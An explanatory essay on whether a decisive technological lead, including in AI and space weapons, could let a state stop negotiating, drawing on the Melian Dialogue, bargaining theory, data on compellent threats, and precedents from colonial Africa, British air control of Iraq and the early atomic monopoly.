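# Can Technological Dominance Free a State from the Need to Negotiate?

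## What does it mean to say that a state no longer needs to negotiate?

States negotiate because each controls something that another wants, such as a border, a trade route, a prisoner, or the choice between peace and war. A state with enough military power to take whatever it wanted without being punished would have little reason to bargain. In the current version of this argument, a country with a large technological lead in surveillance satellites, precision missiles, weapons in orbit and artificial intelligence might be able to find and destroy anything a rival owned while staying out of reach itself. It could then settle its disputes without anyone else's agreement.

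The example people quote most often is the Athenian expedition to Melos in 416 BC. Athens, at the height of its power and sixteen years into a war with Sparta, sent a fleet to the island, which lay about a hundred miles to its south and had refused to join the Athenian empire. *The Humanitarian Aspect of the Melian Dialogue* (Bosworth, 2009) counts 38 warships and 3,000 fighting men against a population of perhaps 3,000. Before the troops did any damage, the Athenian generals sent envoys to the city. Thucydides set out their discussion with the island's rulers almost as a script in *The Peloponnesian War*, his history of the conflict, and historians call this exchange the Melian Dialogue.

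The Athenian envoys refused to discuss whether the attack was just. They told the Melians that right is in question only between equals in power, and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must." The Athenians said this during talks they had made some effort to hold, although people often quote the line as proof that the strong have no use for talk.

### What Athens wanted from Melos

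Bosworth points out that the Athenian generals could not sail home and report that the Melians had the better case, because the assembly had already voted for the expedition and had exiled and fined earlier commanders for a presumed failure in Sicily. Thomas Hobbes, who translated Thucydides in 1629, had noticed that the generals could decide only whether to take the island "by fair or foul means". The talks were an attempt at fair means, since Athens wanted a surrender before the Melians suffered damage or its own men took casualties.

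Waelchli and Shah make the same point in *Crisis Negotiations Between Unequals* by comparing the ways Athens could take Melos. It could gain the island without losses if the Melians gave in, or it could attack and accept the losses. They draw on the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that someone who only gained by carrying out a threat would not bother to make it, so making a threat reveals a wish to avoid the losses of carrying it out. An attack would hurt Athens because it could collect no tribute from dead islanders, and a siege would show every restless subject of Athens that a very small island had dared to refuse.

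The Athenian envoys said openly that Athens would gain by not destroying Melos. When the Melians offered to stay neutral and friendly, the envoys answered that the empire's subjects would see Melian friendship as a sign of Athenian weakness. Part of what Athens wanted from Melos was therefore the effect on people elsewhere. The envoys offered to let Melos keep its land if it became a tribute-paying ally.

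The Melians refused, trusting in the gods and in help from Sparta, which did not come. The Athenians walled the city in and left a force to besiege it. Twice the Melians broke through part of the siege line, and Athens had to send reinforcements. That winter, after some treachery inside the city, Melos surrendered unconditionally. The Athenians killed the grown men they captured, sold the women and children as slaves, and sent 500 colonists to live there.

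Athens itself remained a great power for twelve more years. In 415 BC it invaded Sicily, where, according to Waelchli and Shah, it lost half its army and most of its fleet. In 404 BC, blockaded and starving, it made peace, and the victors pulled down its fortifications.

Scholars have long disagreed about what Thucydides meant. In *Thucydides Traps*, the classicist Neville Morley describes two camps. Realists, who hold that power governs relations between states, take the Athenian speech as a plain description of the world. Their opponents read it as a portrait of the arrogance that led to the disaster in Sicily. In *Mark Carney invoked Thucydides at Davos* (The Conversation, 2026), Morley warns that the famous words belong to characters and that the exchange is a fictional reconstruction, though Bosworth thinks something like it did take place. The fall of Athens doesn't prove that attacking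 Melos was a mistake, since the fleet was lost at Syracuse and for other reasons. But the embassy and the siege belong to Thucydides' narrative, not his invented speeches, and they at least show that a power with overwhelming superiority still preferred to talk first. By its own envoys' reckoning, Athens gained less from the siege than it would have if Melos had accepted its terms.

### Concessions, consent and communication

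The claim that Athens "had no need for dialogue" could mean any of three things, and arguments about powerful states tend to shift between them.

It could mean that Athens had no need to make concessions, which is roughly true. The envoys left with the same terms they had brought, and they ruled out neutrality as soon as the Melians raised it. In many lopsided settlements, the stronger side likewise dictates the terms, but the weaker side still has to sign them.

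Saying that Athens didn't need to negotiate with Melos could mean that it didn't need the Melians' consent. Whether that was true depends on what Athens wanted. It could take the land without their consent, and eventually did, but only the Melians could provide a working island that paid tribute.

Saying that Athens no longer needed to negotiate could also mean that it had no need to communicate at all, whether to make a demand, hear an answer or promise anything. Athens did not act as if this were true. Alker (1980), in *The Dialectical Logic of Thucydides' Melian Dialogue*, shows how much the two sides settled before they reached the main question. They agreed to take points one at a time, with interruptions and without set speeches, and then agreed, less fully, to argue in terms of each other's interests. A state could do without communication only if it wanted nothing from its opponent,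 not even surrender.

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, made this slide in his speech at Davos in January 2026, in which he quoted the Athenian line as a maxim he rejects. According to Global News' *Read the full transcript of Carney’s speech to World Economic Forum*, he said that great powers can go it alone "for now" because they have the markets, the armed forces and the leverage to dictate terms. But going it alone means doing without others' consent, whereas dictating terms means getting that consent while giving little in return. A state with plenty of leverage may be able to dictate terms and still be unable to go it alone.

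The serious disagreement is over whether technology could let a state do without its rivals' consent. Nobody doubts that strong states often concede little, and few people would argue that a state could live without communicating.

### Brute force and coercion

The standard distinction here is between brute force and coercion, which Thomas Schelling drew in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Brute force takes or destroys something directly, without needing the opponent to choose anything. Coercion uses threats, or limited harm with the prospect of more, to make the opponent choose to comply.

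In Schelling's example, a bulldozer can push through an intersection regardless of what other drivers want. The driver of an ordinary car who tries to go first can only threaten a collision, which would hurt both drivers, and hope that the other one sees the threat, values his own car and can brake. Schelling adds that the threat would be useless against a vehicle with nobody in it.

His military example comes from the wars on the American plains. Hunting down and exterminating Comanches was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion. The deaths and burnt houses might look the same in both cases, but the attackers wanted something from the survivors only when they were using coercion.

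Coercion, unlike brute force, requires the attacker to make its demands clear and to convince the victim that complying will stop the pain. Someone who expects to die either way has no reason to comply. The second requirement is *assurance*, a believable promise that an opponent who complies will not face attack or further demands. Melos can be read, at least in part, as a failure of assurance. The Athenian envoys offered survival, but the Melians understood the offer as slavery. Bosworth notes that the Athenians would discuss only whether the city would live, not what their rule would mean in practice.

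Schelling also pointed out that two armies cannot both overpower each other, but two countries can each be fully able to hurt the other, because one side's power to hurt does not cancel the other's. A state may therefore win every contest of strength and remain vulnerable to harm.

Brute force can expel, seize, kill, disarm and block, but it cannot obtain anything that requires the other side to act. Schelling remarks that force alone cannot even lead a horse to water, because one has to drag it. So a large military advantage does not by itself end bargaining. He argued that when nobody doubts who would win, the stronger side may skip the fighting and go straight to coercive bargaining. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, and in his view the Danes submitted because of the threat of violence, which Germany mostly did not have to carry out.

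### The four premises

Schelling did allow for an exception. "With enough military force a country may not need to bargain," he wrote, adding that how much is enough depends on what the opponent has. The claim about technological dominance is that a state could one day have enough force against every opponent, and keep it. This is true only if four conditions hold.

1. Technology lets one state see and strike whatever a rival has, at low cost to itself.
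2. The rival can neither stop this nor hurt back.
3. The leader can get what it wants without the rival's cooperation.
4. The lead lasts.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 together describe an *unanswerable advantage*, which is a lasting military lead that rivals can neither block nor punish severely enough for the leader to care. Premise 3 is about the leader's aims, and no weapon can make it true.

The closest thing to premise 1 in existing warfare is *air superiority*, which means enough control of the air to operate without prohibitive interference from the enemy. Some interference can remain, so a side with air superiority may still lose aircraft, and the enemy may still have missiles, drones and troops on the ground. Having it lets a side fly more freely but doesn't ensure that the other side will give in.

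Premise 2 contains two conditions, because a weaker state can protect itself either by blocking an attack or by making the attacker regret it. The second method is *deterrence*, which means discouraging an action by threatening a response whose harm would outweigh the action's benefits. Schelling's example was the American threat to destroy Soviet society if the Soviet Union attacked. Killing a hundred million people would not have stopped an attack, but the threat of doing so may have discouraged Soviet leaders from launching one. Deterrence requires the other side to believe the threat, and Schelling pointed out that many territories are plainly not worth a war, which makes a threat to fight over them hard to believe.

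Nuclear weapons changed what a weak state can threaten. In earlier wars, according to Schelling, an army usually had to beat the opposing army before it could do its worst to the people behind it, so the power to hurt belonged mostly to the winner. A country with nuclear missiles can devastate an enemy that is defeating it, provided some of its weapons survive. Strategists call the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack a *second-strike capability*. The best-known way to secure it is to keep some of the missiles on submarines. Premise 2 fails against a state with this capability, however far behind that state may be in everything else.

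In debates about artificial intelligence, all of this together is called *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to impose one's preferred outcomes on all rivals and to keep doing so. People who take the prospect seriously suspect that advanced AI might defeat even a second-strike capability, for instance by locating a rival's nuclear-armed submarines. The term can be slightly misleading because it combines premise 3 with the others. Imposing outcomes may take more than destroying a rival's forces, since it may require a great deal of obedience from survivors who have their own aims.

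Athens's siege of Melos in 416 BC is a fair test of these premises. Athens controlled the sea and could reach any island. Melos killed some soldiers at the siege wall but could not stop the siege or strike at Athens, and Sparta, its one potential protector, sent no help. Premises 1 and 2 therefore held about as well as they ever do. Premise 3 held for the land but not for the tribute, and premise 4 held for only a few years.

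### The question in 2026

This year the subject has moved beyond academic debate. In *Military power rising as power of diplomacy falling*, Tucker (2026) reported in October that diplomats, crisis monitors and allies of the United States see military power gaining influence as diplomacy loses it. In January, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that "the law of the jungle" was replacing the rule of law (United Nations, *‘Law of the Jungle’ Replacing Rules-Based Order, Secretary-General Warns*). Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START nuclear treaty for the United States, wrote in September that the country had lost its central role in world diplomacy, to the dismay of its allies (Freedom Frequency, *Nuclear Deterrence Is Changing—So Must Diplomacy*).

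Career diplomats made up 9% of President Trump's diplomatic appointments in his second term, compared with 57% in his first, according to figures from the American Foreign Service Association, the professional body of US diplomats, cited in Small Wars Journal (2026). Meanwhile, the United States and Israel have gone to war with Iran. A post on that war at Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, argued that diplomacy, especially among allies, makes a war more likely to succeed.

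Most of these witnesses are diplomats or work alongside them, so they can be expected to say that the decline of diplomacy is dangerous. They may well be right, but their evidence shows only that a government is negotiating less. It may be doing so because it no longer needs to negotiate, because it wrongly believes it doesn't need to, or because it is out of practice.

The last of these is the diagnosis of A. Wess Mitchell, who ran European affairs at the State Department in Trump's first term. *Recovering the Lost Art of Diplomacy* (Mitchell, 2026) argues that American diplomatic skill withered after the Cold War as the country came to rely on military technology and economic sanctions. Pairing the two is odd in Schelling's terms, because a missile can destroy a radar station without anyone's agreement, while a sanction achieves little until somebody in the target government decides to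 change course. That person has to know what Washington wants and believe that the sanctions will end if he complies. A country that replaces its negotiators with sanctions is therefore still bargaining, but it has fewer people to explain its terms.

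## Would a state certain of victory still have reason to bargain?

If a state has won the technological race and its rival cannot counter its advantage, whether the winner still needs to bargain depends only on premise 3, that it can get what it wants without the rival's cooperation.

Political scientists often treat war as a failed bargain. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) started from the fact that both sides lose lives and money by fighting. Both would therefore have done better to agree beforehand on whatever terms end the war. So even if a state expected to gain more than it lost by fighting, one still has to explain why the two sides did not settle.

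His example is two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. A fight is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so neither will accept less. But any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting.

In the general version, A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A wins a war with probability p, the winner takes the whole prize, and fighting costs A an amount a and B an amount b. A can expect p − a from a war, so it will refuse any settlement that gives it less. B can expect 1 − p − b, so it will refuse any settlement that gives A more than p + b. The *bargaining range*, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, runs from p − a to p + b. If A has a 60% chance of winning and war costs each side 0.2, A will settle for anything above 0.4, and B will let A have anything up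 to 0.8.

Fearon proved that there is always a range of settlements both sides prefer to war under three assumptions: there is one true probability of victory, even if the sides estimate it differently; neither leader likes gambling; and the sides can divide the prize or make up for an uneven division with concessions on other issues. He traced wars between rational states mainly to two obstacles. Leaders hide their true strength and resolve and have reasons to bluff about them, and in some situations they cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

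### Certain victory

Now suppose A has the technological lead. It wins with probability 0.99 and loses only 0.01 by fighting (a = 0.01), while B would lose 0.3. A can expect 0.98 from a war. B can expect −0.29, which is less than the zero it would get by giving up everything. By the formula, the top of the range is 1.29, but A cannot have more than the whole prize, so the range runs from 0.98 to 1, leaving only a fiftieth of the prize to bargain over. A can issue an ultimatum, and B should accept it.

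This result supports the claim that dominance ends negotiation, at least in the sense that A doesn't have to concede anything. A still does slightly better by asking for surrender first, because surrender brings it 1 and war only 0.98. But a leader who valued surprise could reasonably give up the 0.02 and attack without warning.

A state certain of victory has reason to bargain more often than it seems, because the costs of war matter relative to the value of the prize, which is how Fearon measured them. A war that costs A $1 billion counts as 0.01 if the prize is worth $100 billion, and as 0.2 if it is worth $5 billion. A state with interests all over the world has many small disputes, and it may be safe in all of them but find few worth a war.

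### What force captures badly

Fearon also assumed that the winner gets the whole prize. Suppose instead that force can capture only 40% of what A wants, because the other 60% exists only while B cooperates. If A's chance of victory and both sides' costs stay the same, what A can expect to get without B's consent, by going to war, falls from 0.98 to 0.386 (0.99 × 0.4 − 0.01).

The top of the range depends on what becomes of the other 60%. If the war destroys it, B still expects −0.29 from fighting and would accept any deal, so the range runs from 0.386 to 1. A needs B's consent but can get it without making any concessions. If B keeps the 60% even in defeat, as people keep their skills and secrets, B can expect 0.304 from a war and will not let A have more than 0.696, so A has to leave B about 30% of the prize to get a deal. Athens was closer to the first case at Melos, where a siege could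 win the land but would end the tribute.

An open trade route is one of four things powerful states often want that belong at least partly in the 60%. A navy can sink every warship a coastal state owns, but merchant ships return only when their owners expect no attacks, and a few mines or missiles are enough to destroy that confidence. The route stays open only as long as the people on the shore keep choosing not to attack ships.

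Another reason to bargain is hidden material, because bombing destroys only what the attacker can find. Better surveillance helps, but an attacker that has found nine sites cannot tell from the air whether there was a tenth, whereas the people who hid the material know.

Lasting compliance is also hard to get by force. After heavy American bombing in December 1972, North Vietnam signed a peace agreement in which it promised not to conquer the South. It conquered the South in 1975, after American forces had left.

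The last reason to bargain is legitimacy, meaning other people's acceptance that a gain is rightful. A state that has already seized territory may still demand that the previous owner renounce its claim, which only that owner can do.

### Weak states often refuse

Even when A can take the whole prize by force, an ultimatum demanding all of it should work. If A has a 99 percent chance of winning, the target would prefer war to handing over everything only if its own costs of fighting were below 1 percent of the prize's value. Real targets refuse far more often than this calculation implies.

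The political scientist Todd Sechser, in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011), collected 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it did not. Scholars call these threats *compellent*, as distinct from deterrent. The target fully complied in 87 cases, or 41%. Threats succeeded 36% of the time when the threatening state spent more on its military than the target did, and 60% of the time when it spent less. Nuclear-armed states threatening states without nuclear weapons succeeded in 6 of 33 cases, compared with 81 of 177 in all other cases. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Reid Pauly's 2025 book *The Art of Coercion*, cites three counts of American threats alone, which put the success rate at 18%, 29% and 31%.

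These figures don't mean that a state would do better with a smaller army. Sechser counted only explicit demands, so he left out every weak state that gave way before anyone threatened it. He also warned that simple comparisons like these can't replace an analysis that controls for other differences between the cases. And when a threat fails, the stronger state may still take what it wanted by force.

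Part of the pattern may arise because strong states ask for more. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models a state that does not know whether its target is tough or weak. Say the state has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the losses from fighting would be 0.1 for a tough target and 0.3 for a weak one. The state can demand 0.7, which both kinds of target would accept, or 0.9, which only a weak one would. By Sechser's formula, if the state's own losses from fighting would be 0.2, it should risk the larger demand only when it puts the chance of facing a tough target below 40%. If they would be 0.01, it should take the risk at anything up to about 65%. A state that would lose less by fighting therefore makes bolder demands and is refused more often, but on average it still comes out ahead.

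That explanation is compatible with the claim about dominance, since the refusals are just a consequence of ambitious demands. Two other explanations are harder to reconcile with it, because in both, strength makes the threat itself less persuasive.

### Strength and the next demand

In the autumn of 1939 Stalin demanded that Finland give up islands in the Gulf of Finland, move its border back near Leningrad and accept a Soviet naval base at Hanko. The Finns could not hope to beat the Soviet Union. According to Fearon, one of their main reasons for refusing was that they did not trust Stalin to stop there. He had just extracted concessions from the Baltic states, and losing the islands would have left Finland less able to resist the next demand. The Soviet Union attacked on 30 November. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, by the figure Sechser cites, and Finland lost more land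 than Stalin had first asked for. Both sides had reason to prefer the original terms to this war, but Stalin had no way to convince the Finns that he would stop at those terms.

Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, built a general theory on this kind of case. A target that yields shows that it will yield, which invites further demands, so it may fight over something it would rather concede. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, he models this problem in two rounds. The same weak target would accept a demand for 0.9 of the prize if it expected never to hear from the stronger state again. If it expects a second dispute that, given its likelihood and distance in time, matters half as much as the first, it will reject any demand above 0.8, because by fighting today it can pass for a tough state and face a smaller demand tomorrow. Because the stronger state cannot promise to stop, the most it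 can get from this target without a fight falls by a tenth of the prize.

Sechser argues that a strong state can overcome this by asking for less or offering something in return, if it recognises what the target stands to lose by giving in. He explains the curse by arguing that military strength makes that loss harder to judge, so strong states offer too little and end up at war.

A state with an advantage its targets cannot counter can make new demands whenever it likes, unlike a state whose power might fade, and its targets know this. Technology does not solve this problem, since a more complete advantage gives them more reason to expect another demand.

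### Cheap threats

Low-cost weapons may also make it harder for a state to show that it is serious. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's *Cheap Threats* (2016) examines American compellent threats from 1945 to 2007. Announcing the book in *Cheap Threats Has Arrived* (2016), she wrote that the United States always follows through on such threats. Yet her doctoral thesis, *Credibility is Not Enough*, notes that leaders in Iraq, Haiti, Serbia, Afghanistan and Libya dismissed them.

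Her explanation rests on the theory of costly signals. If making a threat requires no sacrifice, determined and half-hearted states will both make it, so the target learns nothing from it. Since the later Cold War, Washington has made force less of a burden through a volunteer army, private contractors, precision weapons, drones, contributions from allies and borrowed money. In her account, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi expected the Americans to bomb for a while and go home. She found that American threats succeeded 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% of the time after it.

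In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, a review of the book, Sechser points out that these percentages come from 19 cases, too few to rule out chance. He also disputes three of the six Cold War successes. Nobody has shown that the American secretary of state's nuclear warning in 1953 reached China. Syrian tanks left Jordan in 1970 because of mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance. North Vietnam had accepted nearly the same terms three months before it signed in January 1973. Without those three cases, the Cold War success rate falls to 27%, about the same as afterwards. Sechser's own data give the underlying theory some support, since threats accompanied by visible troop movements or military manoeuvres worked in 81 of 162 cases, and threats without them worked in 6 of 48.

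His main objection is that force is not cheap enough for the United States. If it were, he argues, no one would have reason to doubt that Washington would keep fighting. Bombing costs it little, but the long ground wars that would let it impose its will on a stubborn government are still expensive. When President Obama said in 2011 that no American ground troops would go to Libya, Qaddafi could see the threat's limits.

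Sechser's reading seems more convincing, but it still allows believers in technological dominance to reply that doubts about American staying power reflect the limits of present weapons. If machines could occupy a country as easily as drones can bomb it, a threat to do so would be credible. The Finnish case would remain a problem, though, because the Finns had no doubt that the Soviet Union could keep fighting.

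### The assurance problem

The Finnish difficulty is an example of what Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls the *assurance dilemma*. Steps that make a threat more believable tend to weaken the assurance that has to go with it. An aircraft carrier off the coast shows that a state can strike, but it can also suggest that the state will strike whatever the target does. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power in general has the same effect, making threats more credible and assurances less so. They propose a reputation for restraint as a remedy. A state can earn this reputation only by holding back when it could press on.

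Complete control can achieve little without assurance, as a criminal example shows. In 2017 hackers linked to North Korea used a program called WannaCry to lock the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. The victims could not break the lock or hit back. Pauly reports in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to his book, that after a week only about 300 had paid and the hackers had made $95,000. Some victims no doubt had copies of their files, but many correctly saw no reason to think that paying would bring the files back.

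Pauly's main evidence comes from captured recordings, archives and interviews about four governments that came under pressure over nuclear weapons programmes. These cases show three ways a target can come to expect punishment whether or not it complies. South Africa's leaders thought that giving way on nuclear weapons would bring no relief, because the same sanctions also punished apartheid. Iran worried that Israel might attack even if it made a deal with Washington. Iraq destroyed its weapons programmes after the 1991 war but admitted only what it thought its enemies already knew, because it feared that revealing anything new would bring more demands. By the late 1990s Saddam had concluded that nothing he did would end the sanctions. He told his advisers that they could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors," and chose the latter.

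Libya, by contrast, gave up its weapons programme in 2003. The invasion of Iraq had frightened Qaddafi, but Pauly found that the fear made him ask for guarantees rather than give in. The Americans and British spent months persuading him. They kept out officials and governments that might wreck the deal, and showed him intelligence they already had on his programme, so he could see that admitting to it would not incriminate him. Eight years later, American and British aircraft helped to overthrow him, which can only have made other states less willing to trust such promises.

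Strong threats sometimes work with very little assurance. Iran scaled back its work on a nuclear weapon in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, though nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly himself reports this, and notes that the Iranians moved part of the programme underground and then began quietly asking for guarantees. His cases are few and concern a weapon that governments are unusually reluctant to give up, so assurance may matter less when the stakes are lower. But they suggest that a frightened target without a believable promise tends to give up only what it must and hide the rest.

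A state whose advantage is so great that nobody can punish it has the most difficulty making its promises credible. Unlike other states, it cannot point to consequences it would face for breaking them, such as an ally's objections or a damaging war. Fearon used the same inability of states to bind themselves in advance to explain *preventive war*, which a state starts because it expects the balance of power to be worse for it later.

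### Leaders who need no consent

Believers in dominance have a good reply. Every argument so far assumes that the leader wants something only a living, cooperating opponent can provide, and the leader may not want any such thing.

The extreme example is a leader who wants the opponent gone. Fearon had to exclude states that enjoy fighting for its own sake, because such a state may prefer war to any settlement. If A regards the war itself as a gain of 0.05, then a is −0.05, and A can expect 1.04 from fighting. The entire prize is worth only 1, so A would attack even if B offered all of it. If A could also carry out its wish safely, bargaining theory would give it no reason to negotiate. The theory could predict only that B, expecting the same treatment whether or not it surrendered, would fight to the end.

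Leaders more often gain the same freedom by limiting their aims. They can give up the 60% that needs cooperation and settle for what force can deliver, such as a destroyed factory, a dead commander or an enemy army pushed back over a border. The bargaining range is then only 0.965 to 1, slightly wider than before because the prize is smaller and the costs are the same. Sechser's data include many cases in which the threat failed and the stronger state then took what it had demanded. In 1990 the United States told Saddam to withdraw his army from Kuwait, and he refused. American and allied forces drove it out after six weeks of combat, so the United States achieved that aim without his agreement.

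Such aims do not always stay limited. If an opponent can rebuild what the leader destroys, the leader must either strike again each time or get an agreement that the opponent will not rebuild. If a strike costs 0.01, and the leader repeats it every year and counts each future year 5% less than the one before, the whole series costs 0.2, twenty times as much as a single strike. A sufficiently rich and safe state might keep this up indefinitely. It would also have to find each new factory, which is where a lead in surveillance would matter most. After 1991, however, the United States needed Iraqi officials to open their files before it could be sure that Saddam had no hidden weapons programmes, even though it had forced his army out of Kuwait without his consent.

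## Did earlier technological leads free states from negotiating?

Earlier technological leads brought results as uneven as those of the American lead over Iraq. In the 1890s European armies in Africa had machine guns and quick-firing artillery, in the 1920s Britain had almost uncontested control of the air over Iraq, and from 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The atomic monopoly is the closest precedent for what people now expect of AI and space weapons, because it was a lead over another great power. The colonial wars come closest to supporting the claim that technological dominance frees a state from the need to negotiate.

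### Machine guns in Africa

On 2 September 1898 an army under the British general Herbert Kitchener fought the forces of the Mahdist State outside its capital, Omdurman, across the Nile from Khartoum. The Mahdists had ruled most of Sudan since 1885, when they took Khartoum and killed General Charles Gordon. Between 35,000 and 50,000 Mahdists attacked Kitchener's army of about 25,800 men over open ground. His army killed about 12,000 of the attackers and wounded another 13,000, while 47 or 48 of its own men died.

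One witness of the battle called it "not a battle but an execution." The Maxim gun, a machine gun that used its own recoil to reload, was only part of the firepower, though it is the part people remember. Kitchener's 52 quick-firing field guns opened fire at about 2,750 metres and did terrible damage before the Mahdists came within range of the Maxims and the infantry's rifles. Nobody in the first charge got closer than 50 metres to the British trenches. Later that morning about 15,000 men attacked a brigade of 3,000 mostly Sudanese soldiers on the plain. The brigade's commander, Hector MacDonald, turned his line to face them and held on with Maxims, artillery and, eventually, reinforcements.

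The British government had sent Kitchener to overthrow the Khalifa, the Mahdist ruler, which did not require the Khalifa's agreement. The Khalifa escaped from Omdurman, but in November 1899 a British-led force killed him in a battle in which three of its own men died. Britain achieved its aim by brute force, with very few losses.

Britain's lead in weapons worked only against the Mahdists. Within days of the battle of Omdurman, Kitchener had to go up the Nile to Fashoda, where a small French expedition had raised its flag. He had far more men there than the French commander, but France had the same weapons as Britain, so the two officers left the matter to their governments. France backed down, largely because the Royal Navy was much stronger than the French fleet. Britain got most of what it wanted, but it had to negotiate with France, and in March 1899 the two countries signed an agreement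 dividing the region.

Two years before Omdurman, Italy lost a war in which it seemed to have the same kind of advantage. In 1889 it had signed the Treaty of Wuchale with Menelik II, the Ethiopian emperor. Only the Italian text made Ethiopia an Italian protectorate, and when Menelik repudiated the treaty, Italy tried to impose its version by force. The war began well for Italy. At Coatit, in January 1895, fewer than 3,900 men under Italian command beat a Tigrayan army of about 19,000, of whom 7,000 had only swords and spears. The Italian-led force lost 95 dead and killed about 1,500.

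At Adwa, on 1 March 1896, between 14,500 and 17,800 Italian and colonial troops faced Menelik's main army of at least 73,000. Menelik had spent years buying modern rifles and artillery from Europeans, including Italians. The Italian brigades lost touch with one another in the mountains. About 6,000 men on the Italian side died, and the Ethiopians captured nearly 4,000. That October, Italy signed a treaty that cancelled the earlier one and recognised Ethiopia's independence. By the end of 1897, Britain and France, which held neighbouring colonies, had also made treaties with Menelik as an equal.

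The weapons mattered at Adwa. Italy lost partly because Ethiopia had bought them, and anyone with money could do the same. The battle shows how narrow the colonial advantage could be. The Mahdists themselves had destroyed an Egyptian army under a British officer, William Hicks, in 1883.

The historian Daniel Headrick made the best-known case that technology enabled European conquest in *The Tools of Empire* (1981). Europeans had traded on the African coast for centuries, but malaria and distance kept them out of most of the interior. In Headrick's account, river steamers and quinine got them in, breech-loading rifles and machine guns let small forces beat large ones, and telegraph cables and railways let them govern the territory they took. Conquest became cheap enough for governments to seize territory that no one would have fought an expensive war for. In the terms of the bargaining model,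 technology lowered the cost of fighting relative to the value of the prize.

In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the international relations scholar J. C. Sharman disputes that this advantage goes back to the start of European expansion. He argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over the big Asian empires until the nineteenth century. The Times Higher Education's review notes that European trading rights in Asia and Africa largely depended on the goodwill of rulers such as the Mughals. Europeans arrived in small bands or private companies, deferred to those rulers and looked for local allies. In the Americas, disease caused many of the deaths. According to the publisher's summary in Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*, Europeans won control of the sea "by default" because the land powers of Asia were largely indifferent to it.

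Headrick and Sharman write mostly about different centuries, so both can be right. Sharman's argument rules out about three hundred years of European empire as an example of technological dominance, but leaves the decades before the First World War, where Headrick's case is strong. Even there, Sharman's emphasis on local allies holds up. About two thirds of Kitchener's army at Omdurman was Egyptian or Sudanese, and Britain afterwards governed Sudan jointly with Egypt, at least nominally. At Coatit, 3,712 of the 3,883 soldiers on the Italian side were *ascari*, locally recruited troops. The European powers didn't need agreement from the people they fought, but they did need local people to do most of the fighting and later to run the territory.

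### Bombers instead of garrisons

Britain conquered Iraq, then usually called Mesopotamia, from the Ottoman Empire in the First World War. Corum's *The Myth of Air Control* puts the British force there at the end of the war at 420,000 men. In 1920 Britain received a League of Nations mandate to administer the country, and a large revolt broke out that summer. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Iraq Revolt of 1920* (2016), over 135,000 trained troops fought about 131,000 rebels, and the revolt was over in less than four months.

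Britain could evidently hold Iraq with an army, but the estimated cost was £25 million a year. Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force, offered to do it for £5 million to £6 million. The RAF was only two years old, and the army and navy would gladly have divided it between them, so Trenchard had much to gain from a job that only aircraft could do cheaply. He had been working on the idea since 1919 with Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of both the army and the air force. They planned to combine a few squadrons with armoured cars and locally recruited soldiers, known as levies. The historian Victor Kiernan describes the thinking behind such schemes as using new military technology to magnify manpower.

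Aircraft had played a modest part in putting down the revolt. The army had one aircraft for every 2,150 soldiers, by the Dupuy Institute's count, compared with one for every 300 in a small war in Somaliland that year. Aircraft bombed rebel positions around the besieged town of Rumaitha and dropped food and ammunition to its garrison. The historian David Omissi points out that nobody had yet tried air control when *The Times* declared in August 1920 that the revolt had tested it and shown it to be inadequate.

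The RAF took command of all British forces in Iraq in October 1922. Officers called its method an inverted blockade because it drove people out instead of shutting them in. The RAF warned a village, then bombed it at intervals so that no one could live there or work the fields until the tribe accepted the government's terms. The method was intended to avoid killing many people, but people died, and bombing meant to disrupt a village often came close to destroying it.

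In November 1923, the RAF bombed an area on the Euphrates for two days to make local chiefs submit to the authorities. The BBC's *The 1920s British air bombing campaign in Iraq* quotes the air minister, Lord Thomson, on the "recalcitrant chiefs" who had refused to come in. Many of the headmen surrendered after the bombing. This was coercion in Schelling's sense, because a bomber could not collect a tax or bring a sheikh to an office and could only pressure him to go himself.

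The RAF reported that air control worked very well, and the government in London agreed that it was good value. But the RAF never relied on aircraft alone. When it took over, it also commanded four companies of armoured cars, some 15,000 Iraqi levies and police, and brigades of Indian infantry. Part of the saving came from paying Iraqis instead of British soldiers. Aircraft were much better at punishing a tribe than at settling a political quarrel. The RAF repeatedly bombed the Kurdish leader Sheikh Mahmud, but he went on rebelling until the early 1930s.

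Air control also depended on a government in Baghdad that would sign agreements with Britain. In 1921 Britain had installed Faisal, a son of the Sharif of Mecca, as king. Omissi judges that the RAF's most important political job in the 1920s was to keep Faisal, and his brother Abdullah in Transjordan, on their thrones. But a king who merely obeyed Britain would have been of little use in ruling Iraqis, so Faisal had some leverage. The two governments signed a treaty in 1922, after long arguments about whether it should mention the mandate, and another in 1930. Under the second treaty, Iraq became independent in 1932 and Britain kept two air bases.

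The bargain lasted only while the government in Baghdad was willing to keep it. In 1941 a government friendly to Germany took power and besieged the British base at Habbaniya. Aircraft from the base helped break the siege, but Britain also had to send ground troops to Baghdad to restore a government it could work with.

### The years of atomic monopoly

In September 1945, a few weeks after Hiroshima, the foreign ministers of the victorious powers met in London. The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, had hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with, but his counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, teased him about it. Byrnes joked that he might pull an atomic bomb out of his pocket if the Russians didn't stop stalling. The conference ended without an agreement.

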